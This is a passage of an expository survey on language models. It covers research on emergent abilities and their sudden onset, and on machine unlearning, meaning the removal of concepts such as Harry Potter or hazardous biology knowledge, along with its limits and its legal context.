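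Schaeffer and colleagues write that some claimed emergent abilities are probably artefacts but that others may be real. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of such abilities as contested. To settle particular cases, researchers have turned to smaller tasks whose parts they can follow one at a time.

### Many jumps behind one smooth curve

A model's average prediction penalty falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first.

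They also assume that the *k*th most useful quantum helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/*k*<sup>α+1</sup>, where α is a positive number. Once a model has learned the first *n*, the avoidable penalty that remains comes from all the others, and adding up their shares gives approximately

remaining penalty ∝ 1/*n*<sup>α</sup>

If α is 0.4, each doubling of *n* lowers the remaining penalty by about 24 per cent. The overall curve is smooth because no single quantum contributes much to it once *n* is large.

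Michaud and colleagues built a task that fits these assumptions. A network received 100 random bits and had to decide whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. Each of 500 subtasks specified which three positions counted, and some subtasks were much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask only above a rough threshold of size or data, and generally learned the common ones first. Yet the average penalty fell smoothly as size or data increased.

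The pattern is less clear in real text. In the Pythia models, the penalty on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a gradual curve could contain many small jumps or none.

The theory also takes for granted that a network learns each skill abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, show how this can come about. In their simplified model, the strength of a skill is the product of two parameters. While both are small, neither can grow quickly, because the benefit of increasing one depends on the size of the other. As they grow, each speeds up the other, until the skill is complete and there is nothing left to gain. The strength, on a scale from 0 to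 1, follows the curve

strength = 1 / (1 + (1/*s* − 1) *e*<sup>−*cft*</sup>)

where *s* is the strength at the start, *f* is how often the skill occurs in the data, *t* is training time and *c* is a constant. If *s* is 0.01, the strength is 0.07 when *cft* reaches 2, then 0.36 at 4, 0.80 at 6 and 0.97 at 8. Most of the learning takes place in the middle of that period. Because *f* and *t* appear only as a product, a skill that is half as common takes exactly twice as long.

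To apply this to a real network, Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network learning a single skill. They could then predict when a two-layer network would acquire each of five such skills as they varied the training time, amount of data or network size. Their predictions of the timing were also correct for a transformer.

The researchers predicted the jumps in advance, which most work on emergence has not done. However, they had designed the task, so they knew what the skills were and how often each occurred. The skills were also equally difficult and did not depend on one another. Nobody has a comparable list of skills and their frequencies for ordinary language.

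The quanta theory may have the timing of learning wrong, even as an account of the overall penalty. If a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency, the penalty should fall faster with model size than with the number of training steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes the Domino model, in which the penalty falls at the same rate with both, and finds this closer to published results. The paper does not present the Domino model as a full description either.

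### Rules that several tasks share

Skills in a real language do depend on one another. A model that cannot form a grammatical sentence will do badly at almost every writing task, and learning grammar should improve many tasks together. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, make this part of their definition. They call a capability emergent only if it meets three conditions:

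- performance jumps on a task that requires the capability
- performance on several tasks jumps at the same time
- the jumps coincide with the model learning a regularity in the process that generates the data.

An isolated jump on a benchmark would not qualify, whatever the scoring.

Researchers trained a small transformer on an invented language with a grammar and rules about which words could go together. For example, the words "walk" and "tall" could describe a man but not a telephone. The language had 900 people and things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The model learned to produce sentences freely, to put scrambled sentences in order and to build sentences from given words.

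The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never obeying the rules for verbs to almost always obeying them. Soon afterwards, it also improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and building them from given words. The prediction penalty dropped at these same points, so the way the tasks were scored cannot have created the jumps.

The model took much longer to learn the rules for adjectives. At first it seemed only to have memorized the word pairs it had seen, which could give it a score of at most 20 per cent. It later reached 30 to 35 per cent, so it must have begun to accept new pairs.

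Lubana and colleagues compare this change to percolation, the process by which scattered connections join into one large network. Suppose the model has read that a man walks, that a lawyer walks and that a man is tall. These three facts form a chain from "lawyer" to "tall", although no sentence has put the two words together. With few facts, there are only short, separate chains. If there are *E* entities and *K* properties, and facts arrive at random, most of the chains merge into one large cluster once the number of known pairs passes about

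√(*EK*)

With 100 entities and 400 properties, that is only 200 of the 40,000 possible pairs.

According to the formula, the model should take twice as long to start generalising when there are four times as many properties. The timing for the adjective rules matched this prediction. But the delay in learning to unscramble sentences that used those rules grew with *K*<sup>3/2</sup>, or eightfold for four times as many properties. Lubana and colleagues don't explain the difference. The match for adjectives also doesn't establish that the transformer follows chains of this kind internally.

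### When identical training gives different results

Most graphs of ability against size show one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size and found that chance had a large effect on ability. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that determines their starting parameters, among other things.

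The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, some models handled the longer sums well and others failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually.

A gradual rise of this kind can easily look like a jump. Suppose a model scores 90 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If 30, 45 and 60 per cent of models succeed at three increasing sizes, the average score rises from 27 to about 41 and then to 54. But if a researcher trains only one model at each size, the most likely scores are 0, 0 and 90.

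Both sides of the dispute over scoring are partly right. The two groups of models do differ, and they remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the worst penalty on any token in the answer. But an ability can become possible at a different model size from the one where the jump appears. Successful models first appeared quite abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, when most models of that size still failed.

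Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources to train hundreds of large models from scratch, so they took two from the Qwen family and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, then trained the resulting models on that mixture. When a tenth of the text was questions, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25 per cent or more. The copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above 25 per cent.

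Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average, so the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Repairing a damaged model may also differ from training one from scratch.

### Learning where to look

Training runs may differ partly because their attention heads learn the right pattern at different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different seeds for each size. In one test, the prompt was the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9.

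All ten runs learned the task at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the time varied from run to run. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. Probability is a continuous measure, so Schaeffer and colleagues' argument does not apply here.

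To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues recorded where each head attended in the first copy that could do the task, then made heads in the previous copy attend to the same places. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, even though the previous copy kept all its own parameters. That copy must already have had most of what the task required, and mainly lacked the ability to find the relevant tokens. Two of the heads formed the induction pair that lets a model continue a repeated sequence.

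The researchers chose the 16 heads that had the largest effect on this prompt, so the recovery looks somewhat better than it would on a fresh prompt. They got similar results on three other tasks, including working out from a sentence who had received something.

An artificial task suggests why such patterns are hard to find. A one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Two of the three bits give no information about the output, because the third can still make the total odd or even. An attention head that has found only two of the right positions therefore doesn't lower the penalty. Training went through long periods without progress, broken by sudden drops in the penalty. The researchers examined one drop closely and found that it occurred when two heads together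 found the positions for one output bit.

When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the attention heads towards the right positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Longer inputs slowed learning, and with 32-bit inputs, networks had learned only the simplest patterns after 10,000 steps.

The mathematics of attention may be part of the reason some abilities appear suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analysed a one-layer network that learns to copy. With standard attention, the theory predicts a sudden switch to the copying pattern. With a simplified form called linear attention, most of the pattern develops gradually.

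The results on attention help explain the two groups that Zhao and colleagues found. If a model learns a pattern at an unpredictable time in each training run, and larger models tend to learn it sooner, then more of the larger models will have learned it by the end of training. But the Pythia models in this study all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. A jump in probability could also follow earlier progress that the probability did not reflect, as happened in the network that learned to add modulo 113.

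### The order in which models learn

When a model learns a skill can be partly random even if models learn skills in much the same order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order is similar across models. Its "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, with simple skills before the combinations that use them, although nobody arranges the training text in that order.

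They used 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might be turning "run" into "running" or writing a word in capitals, and the composite of the two is turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested copies of models saved about every 20 billion tokens during training. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families trained on different text.

The models first learned to copy and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. They then learned to change between capital and small letters, then to produce forms such as plurals, and then to translate. They learned multi-step arithmetic and most of the harder combinations late or not at all.

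Liu and colleagues compared the order in each pair of models with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. They cover 45 pairs from ten models, but the paper's description of the experiment leaves out one of the ten, Pythia-2.8B. Without that model, the average is 0.82.

The agreement depends heavily on what counts as having learned a task. The figure of 0.81 is based on a fixed threshold of 80 per cent accuracy. The table shows the results for nine models under other definitions.

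| A model has learned a task when its accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, for three saved copies in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| half of its own best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of its own best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues defend fixed thresholds with a fair objection to relative ones. A weak model whose best score on a task is 10 per cent would reach half of its best at 5 per cent, when it still cannot do the task in any useful sense. However, fixed thresholds may exaggerate how similar the models' learning orders are, because the researchers put all the tasks that a model never learned together in last place. Two models that fail at the same hard tasks are then counted as matching on those tasks.

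Composite tasks usually appeared no earlier than their parts, as in 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues report. The composite appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3, so 29 per cent of cases broke the expected order. Liu and colleagues also defined a stricter violation rate, the share of all combinations of composite, part and model in which the composite came first, but they do not report it.

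All three cases in which a composite preceded both parts involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences, while the composites mostly used single words, so the part may have been harder than the combination. But the count of 54 includes ties, and the saved copies were so far apart that a composite could come slightly before its parts undetected.

Even if models always learned a combination after its parts, that would not prove that they build the combination from those parts. Ordinary text contains many plurals and capital letters but far fewer plurals in capitals, so the quanta theory would also predict that the combination comes later. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need combinations that are more common in the training text than their parts.

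Finally, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's internal representations can be used to predict how it learns a task. For each task, they extracted a function vector, a representation that can make a model perform the task without examples. They left out one composite task at a time and estimated its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The average *R*² over 26 composite tasks was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. An *R*² of 1 would mean that the estimated curve had exactly the right shape.

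*R*² here measures only the shape of a curve, so an estimate could rise at the right time and still be much too high or too low. Even a poor estimate would often score fairly well, because most learning curves rise. The average error in accuracy, a more informative measure, was about 11 percentage points when the estimate could draw on other composite tasks and about 24 when it could draw only on simple ones. A model's performance on the parts therefore does not fully predict how well it combines them, as with the models that knew two facts but could not join them.

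The method also cannot yet forecast what a model will learn next, because it estimates accuracy on a composite at a given point in training from the model's accuracy on the other tasks at that same point. It can, however, fill in the learning curve of a task that nobody tested during training.

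## Removing a concept from a model

A developer may want to remove a concept from a trained model because a film studio owns a character, a person wants their details deleted, or a body of knowledge is dangerous. Researchers call attempts to do this machine unlearning. If a concept combines things the model learned from many documents, removing it should be hard, because other concepts depend on the same parts.

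### Spiderman and school chemistry

Suppose a company deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data and trains a new image generator. Bogen and colleagues argue that the new model could still learn to draw the character from what is left, which may include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. To be safe, the company could also delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, but this would remove many other concepts from the model too.

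The image generator CommonCanvas learned only from pictures with Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still produce pictures that resemble him, because people had licensed their own photographs from places such as Disney World.

Toxic chemistry is harder to remove than Spiderman. A company removing Spiderman knows what to look for, but the formulas of some toxic molecules can be worked out from ordinary school chemistry. Deleting dangerous documents may not help, because every document involved may be harmless on its own, and deleting all school chemistry would make the model useless for chemistry. Bogen and colleagues add that a formula alone does not enable anyone to make the molecule, so what a model contains is only part of the danger.

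### Three ways to intervene

A developer can delete training data and train a new model, change the existing model's parameters, or block unwanted outputs without changing the model. These methods affect different kinds of information.

| Method | Observed information | Latent information | Higher-order concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete data and retrain | removes the effect of the deleted examples | may weaken it, with no guarantee | may weaken them, with no guarantee |
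| Change the parameters | makes it less likely to appear, usually with no guarantee of removal | can target it, with varying success | can target them, with varying success |
| Block outputs | hides it but leaves it in the model | hides what the filter recognises | hides what the filter recognises |

Of the three, only retraining guarantees that particular examples had no effect on the parameters, but it is often too expensive for large models. Some faster methods offer the same guarantee, but a developer has to plan for them before the first training run. The guarantee doesn't extend to the model's outputs. If a company deletes every document that contains Susan's phone number and retrains the model, the model could still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

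Most work on removing concepts from language models changes the parameters, through further training or direct edits. Bogen and colleagues class this as a way of suppressing outputs, since it makes unwanted text less likely without establishing what remains in the model. Its advantage is that it can target a concept that nobody could delete from a dataset. A filter can also target such a concept, but it has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole still contains the concept.

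### Untraining and unlearning

The word "unlearning" covers two different aims, according to Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (April 2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, and keep "unlearning" for removing whatever those examples have in common. If *D* is all the training data, *S* the examples that a developer has picked out, and *S*<sub>full</sub> every example of the same concept in *D*, then the ideal results are

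untraining: a model trained on *D* without *S*

unlearning: a model trained on *D* without *S*<sub>full</sub>

For example, a developer might pick two circles and one star to remove from a shape classifier that learned from many circles and only a few stars. After untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it learned enough from the remaining circles, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong.

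How much untraining changes a model depends on how far it had memorised the examples. One measure of this is

memorisation = P(right answer after training with the example) − P(right answer after training without it)

If someone labels a picture of a cat as a chair, a model will give that answer only if it trained on the picture, so the score might be 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the score might be 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01. Untraining the ordinary picture therefore barely changes the model, while unlearning the concept of cats would require a large change.

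The two aims also call for different algorithms. Triantafillou and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2024), who studied corrupted training data. Methods designed for untraining failed badly when the researchers could identify only some of the corrupted examples, because the methods did not generalise to the rest.

The definition of unlearning works only if a specific part of the training data represents the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities such as detecting edges in images, which many kinds of examples can teach. The chemistry example raises the same difficulty, since no particular set of school lessons is about toxic molecules. If a model trained without a concept's examples could still infer the concept from other material, even perfect unlearning, as they define it, would not rule that out.

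### Facts that other facts imply

The same problem arises with single facts. Suppose a model has learned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, that her husband is Xavier Ross, and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses simplified family rules under which the second and third facts imply the first. If only the first is deleted, it can still be deduced from the other two. Models are often bad at combining two facts without writing out the steps, but anyone who gets both facts from the model can combine them.

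Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if the remaining facts no longer imply it. There is usually a choice of what else to delete, since removing either Camila's marriage or Wyatt's father breaks this particular deduction. They call a set of deletions minimal if it prevents every deduction of the target and no smaller part of it would do so. They then score a method on

recall = share of a minimal set that the method removed

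accuracy = share of all other facts that the model kept

using whichever minimal set gives the higher recall.

To test this, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules such as the one about Camila. They fine-tuned four models on the facts, then used four methods to try to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the parameters to raise the prediction penalty on the fact, which is the reverse of training. It could remove just the target fact with little damage.

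Deep unlearning was much harder, because it could require removing more than ten facts for a single target. No method reached 0.8 on both measures for any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77 per cent of the other facts when recall reached 0.8. Even at that recall, a fifth of the minimal set remains, so the target may still be deducible. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. In the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved over 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

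These models are small and old, and the people in the test were invented. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (September 2026) tested two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, on facts about the Harry Potter books that the models already had. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still have the facts that Arthur Weasley is their father and Molly is their mother. Either fact is enough to infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

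Deleting one of the two facts about the parents in each route is enough to block both routes. Wang and colleagues choose which facts to delete by finding a minimum cut, the set that blocks both routes and has the lowest total when the model's confidence in each fact is added up. If the model's confidence is 0.9 and 0.8 for the two facts about Arthur and 0.95 and 0.7 for the two about Molly, the minimum cut removes the facts with 0.8 and 0.7.

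For each model, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting routes and tried five unlearning methods. The table shows the results for one method, which also trains the model on facts it should keep. The forgetting score is 0 if every route is as strong as before and 1 if every route is broken.

| Facts deleted | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
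|---|---|---|---|---|
| targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| targets and the minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

With two of the other methods, deleting all the supporting facts did even more damage, reducing Gemma's score on a reasoning test to zero. The minimum cut avoided that collapse, but in Gemma it left many routes open. It also worked less well with more targets. In Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, perhaps partly because the search for supporting facts missed more routes for the added targets.

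Deleting only the target facts, and not the facts that support them, also raised the forgetting score. The damage presumably spread to related facts, as one would expect if they share parts of the model. This spread makes a fact harder to deduce, but it also harms what a developer wants to keep.

### Erasing whole subjects

A developer who wants to remove everything about a subject cannot list the facts in advance. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the model itself to recognise the subject. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025, compares the model's predictions after two introductions, one describing the writer as an expert on the subject and the other describing the writer as a novice. It then trains the model towards

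new probability ∝ old probability × (probability for a novice ÷ probability for an expert)<sup>η</sup>

where η sets the strength of the change. Suppose the subject is Harry Potter, the text is "Harry's best friend is" and η is 1. If "Ron" has a probability of 0.6 normally, 0.8 for an expert and 0.1 for a novice, its new weight is 0.6 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.075. If "Tom" has 0.02 normally, 0.01 for an expert and 0.05 for a novice, its new weight is 0.02 × 0.05/0.01 = 0.1, so the model should now prefer "Tom". A second part of the training keeps predictions on other text as they were, and smaller models need a third part to keep their writing fluent.

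Gandikota and colleagues judge success by whether the model has lost its knowledge of the subject and kept its other abilities, whether it still writes fluently when the subject comes up, and whether attempts to extract the erased knowledge fail. In their main test, they erased hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The table shows accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

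| Model | Hazardous biology, before | Hazardous biology, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4% | 29.7% | 58.5% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3% | 32.2% | 63.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 33.1% | 80.8% | 78.4% |

General knowledge fell by about 2 to 5 percentage points. To measure fluency, the researchers had a different model calculate the perplexity of what the edited model wrote about the erased subject. For Zephyr, perplexity rose from 6.0 to 10.9, while two rival methods raised it to about 25.

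The effect is large and the side effects are fairly small, but the result shows only that the models can no longer pick the right answers. Bogen and colleagues point out that multiple-choice tests of this kind don't allow open-ended reasoning, in which a model might work out an answer from the knowledge that remains. ELM's training target also covers only what the model writes, so a model that writes like a novice may still contain the knowledge an expert would use.

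Most methods of this kind change the MLPs, but a model also has some information about a subject in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (June 2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, introduced a method called EMBER for editing them. It splits the embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share, so that each embedding is a sum:

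embedding = *y*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + … + remainder

Here each *z* is the direction of a feature and each *y* is the amount of that feature in the token. If one feature links "Hogwarts", "wand" and "Harry", EMBER subtracts that feature's term from each of the three embeddings and leaves the rest of each embedding unchanged. "Harry" can then lose its connection with wizards but still work as a first name.

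The researchers tried to erase 18 subjects, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. EMBER, which changes a model's embeddings, on its own lowered Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased subject from 84 to 46 per cent. Random changes of the same size to the same embeddings lowered it only to 77 per cent, so the direction of the edit matters. EMBER worked best when combined with a method that changes the MLPs. In Gemma, one such method, CRISP, lowered accuracy on the erased subject from 73 to 33 per cent but also lowered accuracy on similar subjects from 89 to 71 per cent. With EMBER added, accuracy was 29 per cent on the erased subject and 82 per cent on similar subjects.

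When Gemma had to write its own answers, adding EMBER to CRISP raised its accuracy on the erased subject from 2 to 10 per cent and on similar subjects from 42 to 69 per cent. Some of the apparent forgetting with CRISP alone may therefore have been general damage to the model.

Suslik and colleagues also asked the edited models about other things that involve the same words. After they erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model did not recognise him but could still describe Prince Harry. Erasing Valentine's Day from Llama did more harm. The model described the scent of a rose normally, but it defined "romance" as a style of music and got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Such failures were most common for words closely tied to the erased subject, and they also occurred with methods that do not change the embeddings. EMBER changed at most 174 tokens for any subject.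 Because those tokens are English, the edit would not remove the same subject in another language.

Researchers have often managed to recover knowledge that earlier methods seemed to have removed, and adding EMBER made this considerably harder.

### What remains in the activations

A model can stop giving an answer while its activations still contain it, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) explains. A model's last step gives each token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If moving the activation in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities stay the same, so information encoded along that direction doesn't affect the output. Unlearning can therefore succeed by making the last step insensitive to the information.

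To test whether this happens, the researchers trained a probe for each layer to generate answers from that layer's activations. They tested models that had supposedly forgotten information about invented authors, news articles or hazardous biology. In one news example, the model was asked which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with a common method, it answered 2004, but the probe on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. On all three kinds of material, the probes generally recovered more of the information than the models' answers contained.

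The researchers trained the probes on 80 per cent of the questions that the models were supposed to have forgotten and tested them on the rest. Some of the probes' success could therefore come from training on related questions. Whether the model uses the information matters less here than in earlier experiments with probes, because removal is meant to eliminate the information.

Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models to defeat the probes as well as to withhold the answers. On questions about the invented authors, their method lowered the share of answers that gave away the correct one from 26.7 per cent to 13.0 per cent, while the best alternative lowered it to 15.6 per cent. On the news articles, their method did about as well as the alternatives on the ordinary test of knowledge and better on most tests of how well the forgetting lasted.

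### Grounds for optimism

Some concepts are easier to separate than the Spiderman argument suggests. Gemma's knowledge of Harry Potter could be removed without removing its knowledge of Prince Harry, and suppressing the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B hardly affected what the model recalled about Donald Trump. Concepts may also be easier to separate in larger models. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, most methods did less damage in the larger models, and ELM did not need its extra training for fluency in the largest ones.

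The most promising approach is to filter the data before pretraining, so that the model never learns the concept. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. The models lacked much of that knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect was also far more durable than that of methods applied after training.

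This shows that a developer can keep a specialised subject out of a model without ruining the model, at least at that size. The developer still has to decide what belongs to the subject. Filtering works best when the knowledge is concentrated in recognisable documents, and in the chemistry example it is not. A model might also infer a missing fact from hints, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did with the coded cities. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. Filtering also cannot remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, unless its developer is willing to train it again.

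### Deletion requests in Europe

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, with exceptions such as the public interest. Lawyers and researchers still debate how this right applies to a trained model. A request that concerns only the use of someone's data in training calls for untraining, and the most direct way to meet it would be to retrain the model without the data. Retraining is expensive, and someone must first find all the relevant data and decide, for instance, whether to delete a photograph in which the person appears in the background.

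Retraining would not stop the model from producing or inferring the same details, so a person who objects to what the model writes needs those outputs suppressed. A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is a precedent for accepting suppression. It required Google to remove links from search results in the member states, but not from every version of its search engine worldwide. Bogen and colleagues read the ruling as not necessarily requiring deletion of the underlying data, though a court might treat a language model differently from a search engine. A filter also has to recognise a person's details to block them, so the company may have to keep the data that the person asked it to delete.

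## Where a deduction ends and an ability begins

Before a company can delete a concept, it has to decide whether the concept is a stated fact, something that follows from stated facts, or a more general ability. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues place deductions and abilities on one spectrum, with no line dividing them. At least six properties could be used to draw that line: the number of reasoning steps, absence from the training text, sudden appearance, a separate internal pattern, use in new contexts and resistance to removal.

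The table applies them to seven things that models learn, ordered roughly from simple to complex. "Unclear" covers both mixed evidence and a lack of tests.

| | Steps | Absent from training text | Abrupt onset | Own internal pattern | Works in new contexts | Hard to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining two facts | two | often | in a small model | yes | partly | if other facts imply the answer |
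| Identity of City 50337 | unclear | yes | unclear | unclear | yes | unclear |
| Barack Obama | unclear | mostly not | unclear | yes | yes | not in one model |
| Opposites | one | partly | unclear | yes | yes | unclear |
| Addition | several at once | partly | in a small network | yes, several | yes | unclear |
| Learning a task from a prompt | two or more | often | yes | yes | partly | not in small models |
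| Combining five or six skills | five or six | mostly | unclear | unclear | partly | unclear |

No column in the table separates the upper rows from the lower ones. Joining two facts, supposedly the simplest case, meets about as many criteria as addition does.

### Six candidate lines

The number of steps separates a deduction from an ability only in extreme cases. Working out that Carlos will be in Philadelphia takes one inference, while multiplying two five-digit numbers takes dozens. But getting from Pushkin's age at death to Nebraska's state flower takes more steps than completing a repeated sequence, and only completing the sequence is a general skill. The count is also unreliable, because Llama could give the birth year of a film's director without any sign in its activations of the director's name, the expected intermediate step.

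Checking whether something is absent from the training text correctly identifies the identity of City 50337 as a higher-order concept, since no exchange contained it. The test works poorly for Barack Obama, because documents state most of what a model knows about him. It also can't distinguish latent information from higher-order concepts, because all latent information is absent from the training text by definition, whether it concerns Carlos's trip or a new proof.

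Abrupt improvement is not a reliable sign that a model has gained a new ability. Induction heads formed within a short period early in training, but the small model that joined two facts also improved abruptly, after a long delay, and it was only making deductions. Pythia's arithmetic ability developed gradually over the part of training that researchers examined.

A separate internal pattern is not enough to distinguish an ability from a deduction. The ability to find opposites has such a pattern, since researchers could replace "opposite" with "synonym" inside the model without changing the word it was applied to or the language. But when a model makes a deduction about Dallas that involves Texas, Texas has its own features too.

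Deciding whether a network contains a given pattern is also hard. Researchers usually propose an algorithm, match each of its variables to some function of the activations, and check that changing those activations has the predicted effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can match any algorithm to any network if they allow functions of any complexity. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random parameters.

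Allowing only linear functions avoids this problem but may miss nonlinear patterns. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has found a pretrained language model that represents such a variable nonlinearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. The restriction is therefore reasonable for now, but the answer still depends on it.

The criterion of use in new contexts fits Claude's table entry for 6 and 9, which helps with both sums and journal citations. It fits the idea of an opposite less well, because the function vector for antonyms changes with the format of the prompt. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) measure reuse by how much a small change to a parameter raises the prediction penalty, averaged over many texts. If changing one parameter raises the penalty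 by 1 bit on each of 100 texts, the average rise is 1 bit, but if changing another raises it by 1 bit on only one of those texts, the average is 0.01 bits.

Merullo and colleagues used this idea to remove the parts of a model that mattered to few texts. The model became worse at reciting its training text and answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its logical reasoning and could still answer questions about a text it was given. This is the most promising of the six lines, though the measure is continuous, so someone would have to choose the cut-off.

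Knowledge of toxic chemistry is harder to remove from a model than a fact stated in a single document, because it follows from ordinary school lessons. But a single family relationship may also be hard to remove, since making it impossible to deduce could require deleting more than ten facts. Researchers have, however, removed Gemma's knowledge of Harry Potter without removing its knowledge of Prince Harry.

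### A simpler description

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes calling an ability emergent only if it comes from a coarse-grained mechanism inside the model, one that can be used to predict the model's behaviour without reference to individual parameters. The idea comes from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed quantities with a few broad ones. For example, an engineer can predict how a fluid flows from a few quantities, such as its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule.

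A broad description can even predict better than a detailed one. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) cites work by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi on effective information, which measures how many bits a system's present state, picked at random, reveals about its next state. Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it never moves. The next state is equally likely to be any of the four, an uncertainty of 2 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty in three cases out of four and none in the other, so the effective information is

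2 − ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits

If we merge the first three states into one, the system has two states and always stays in its current state. The effective information rises to 1 bit.

Krakauer and colleagues apply their test to three-digit addition, where scores jump as models grow. They do not accept the jump as evidence of emergence, because it does not show whether the larger network is organised differently inside. A computer program may also do nothing useful until its last component is added, but that jump in performance would not make it emergent.

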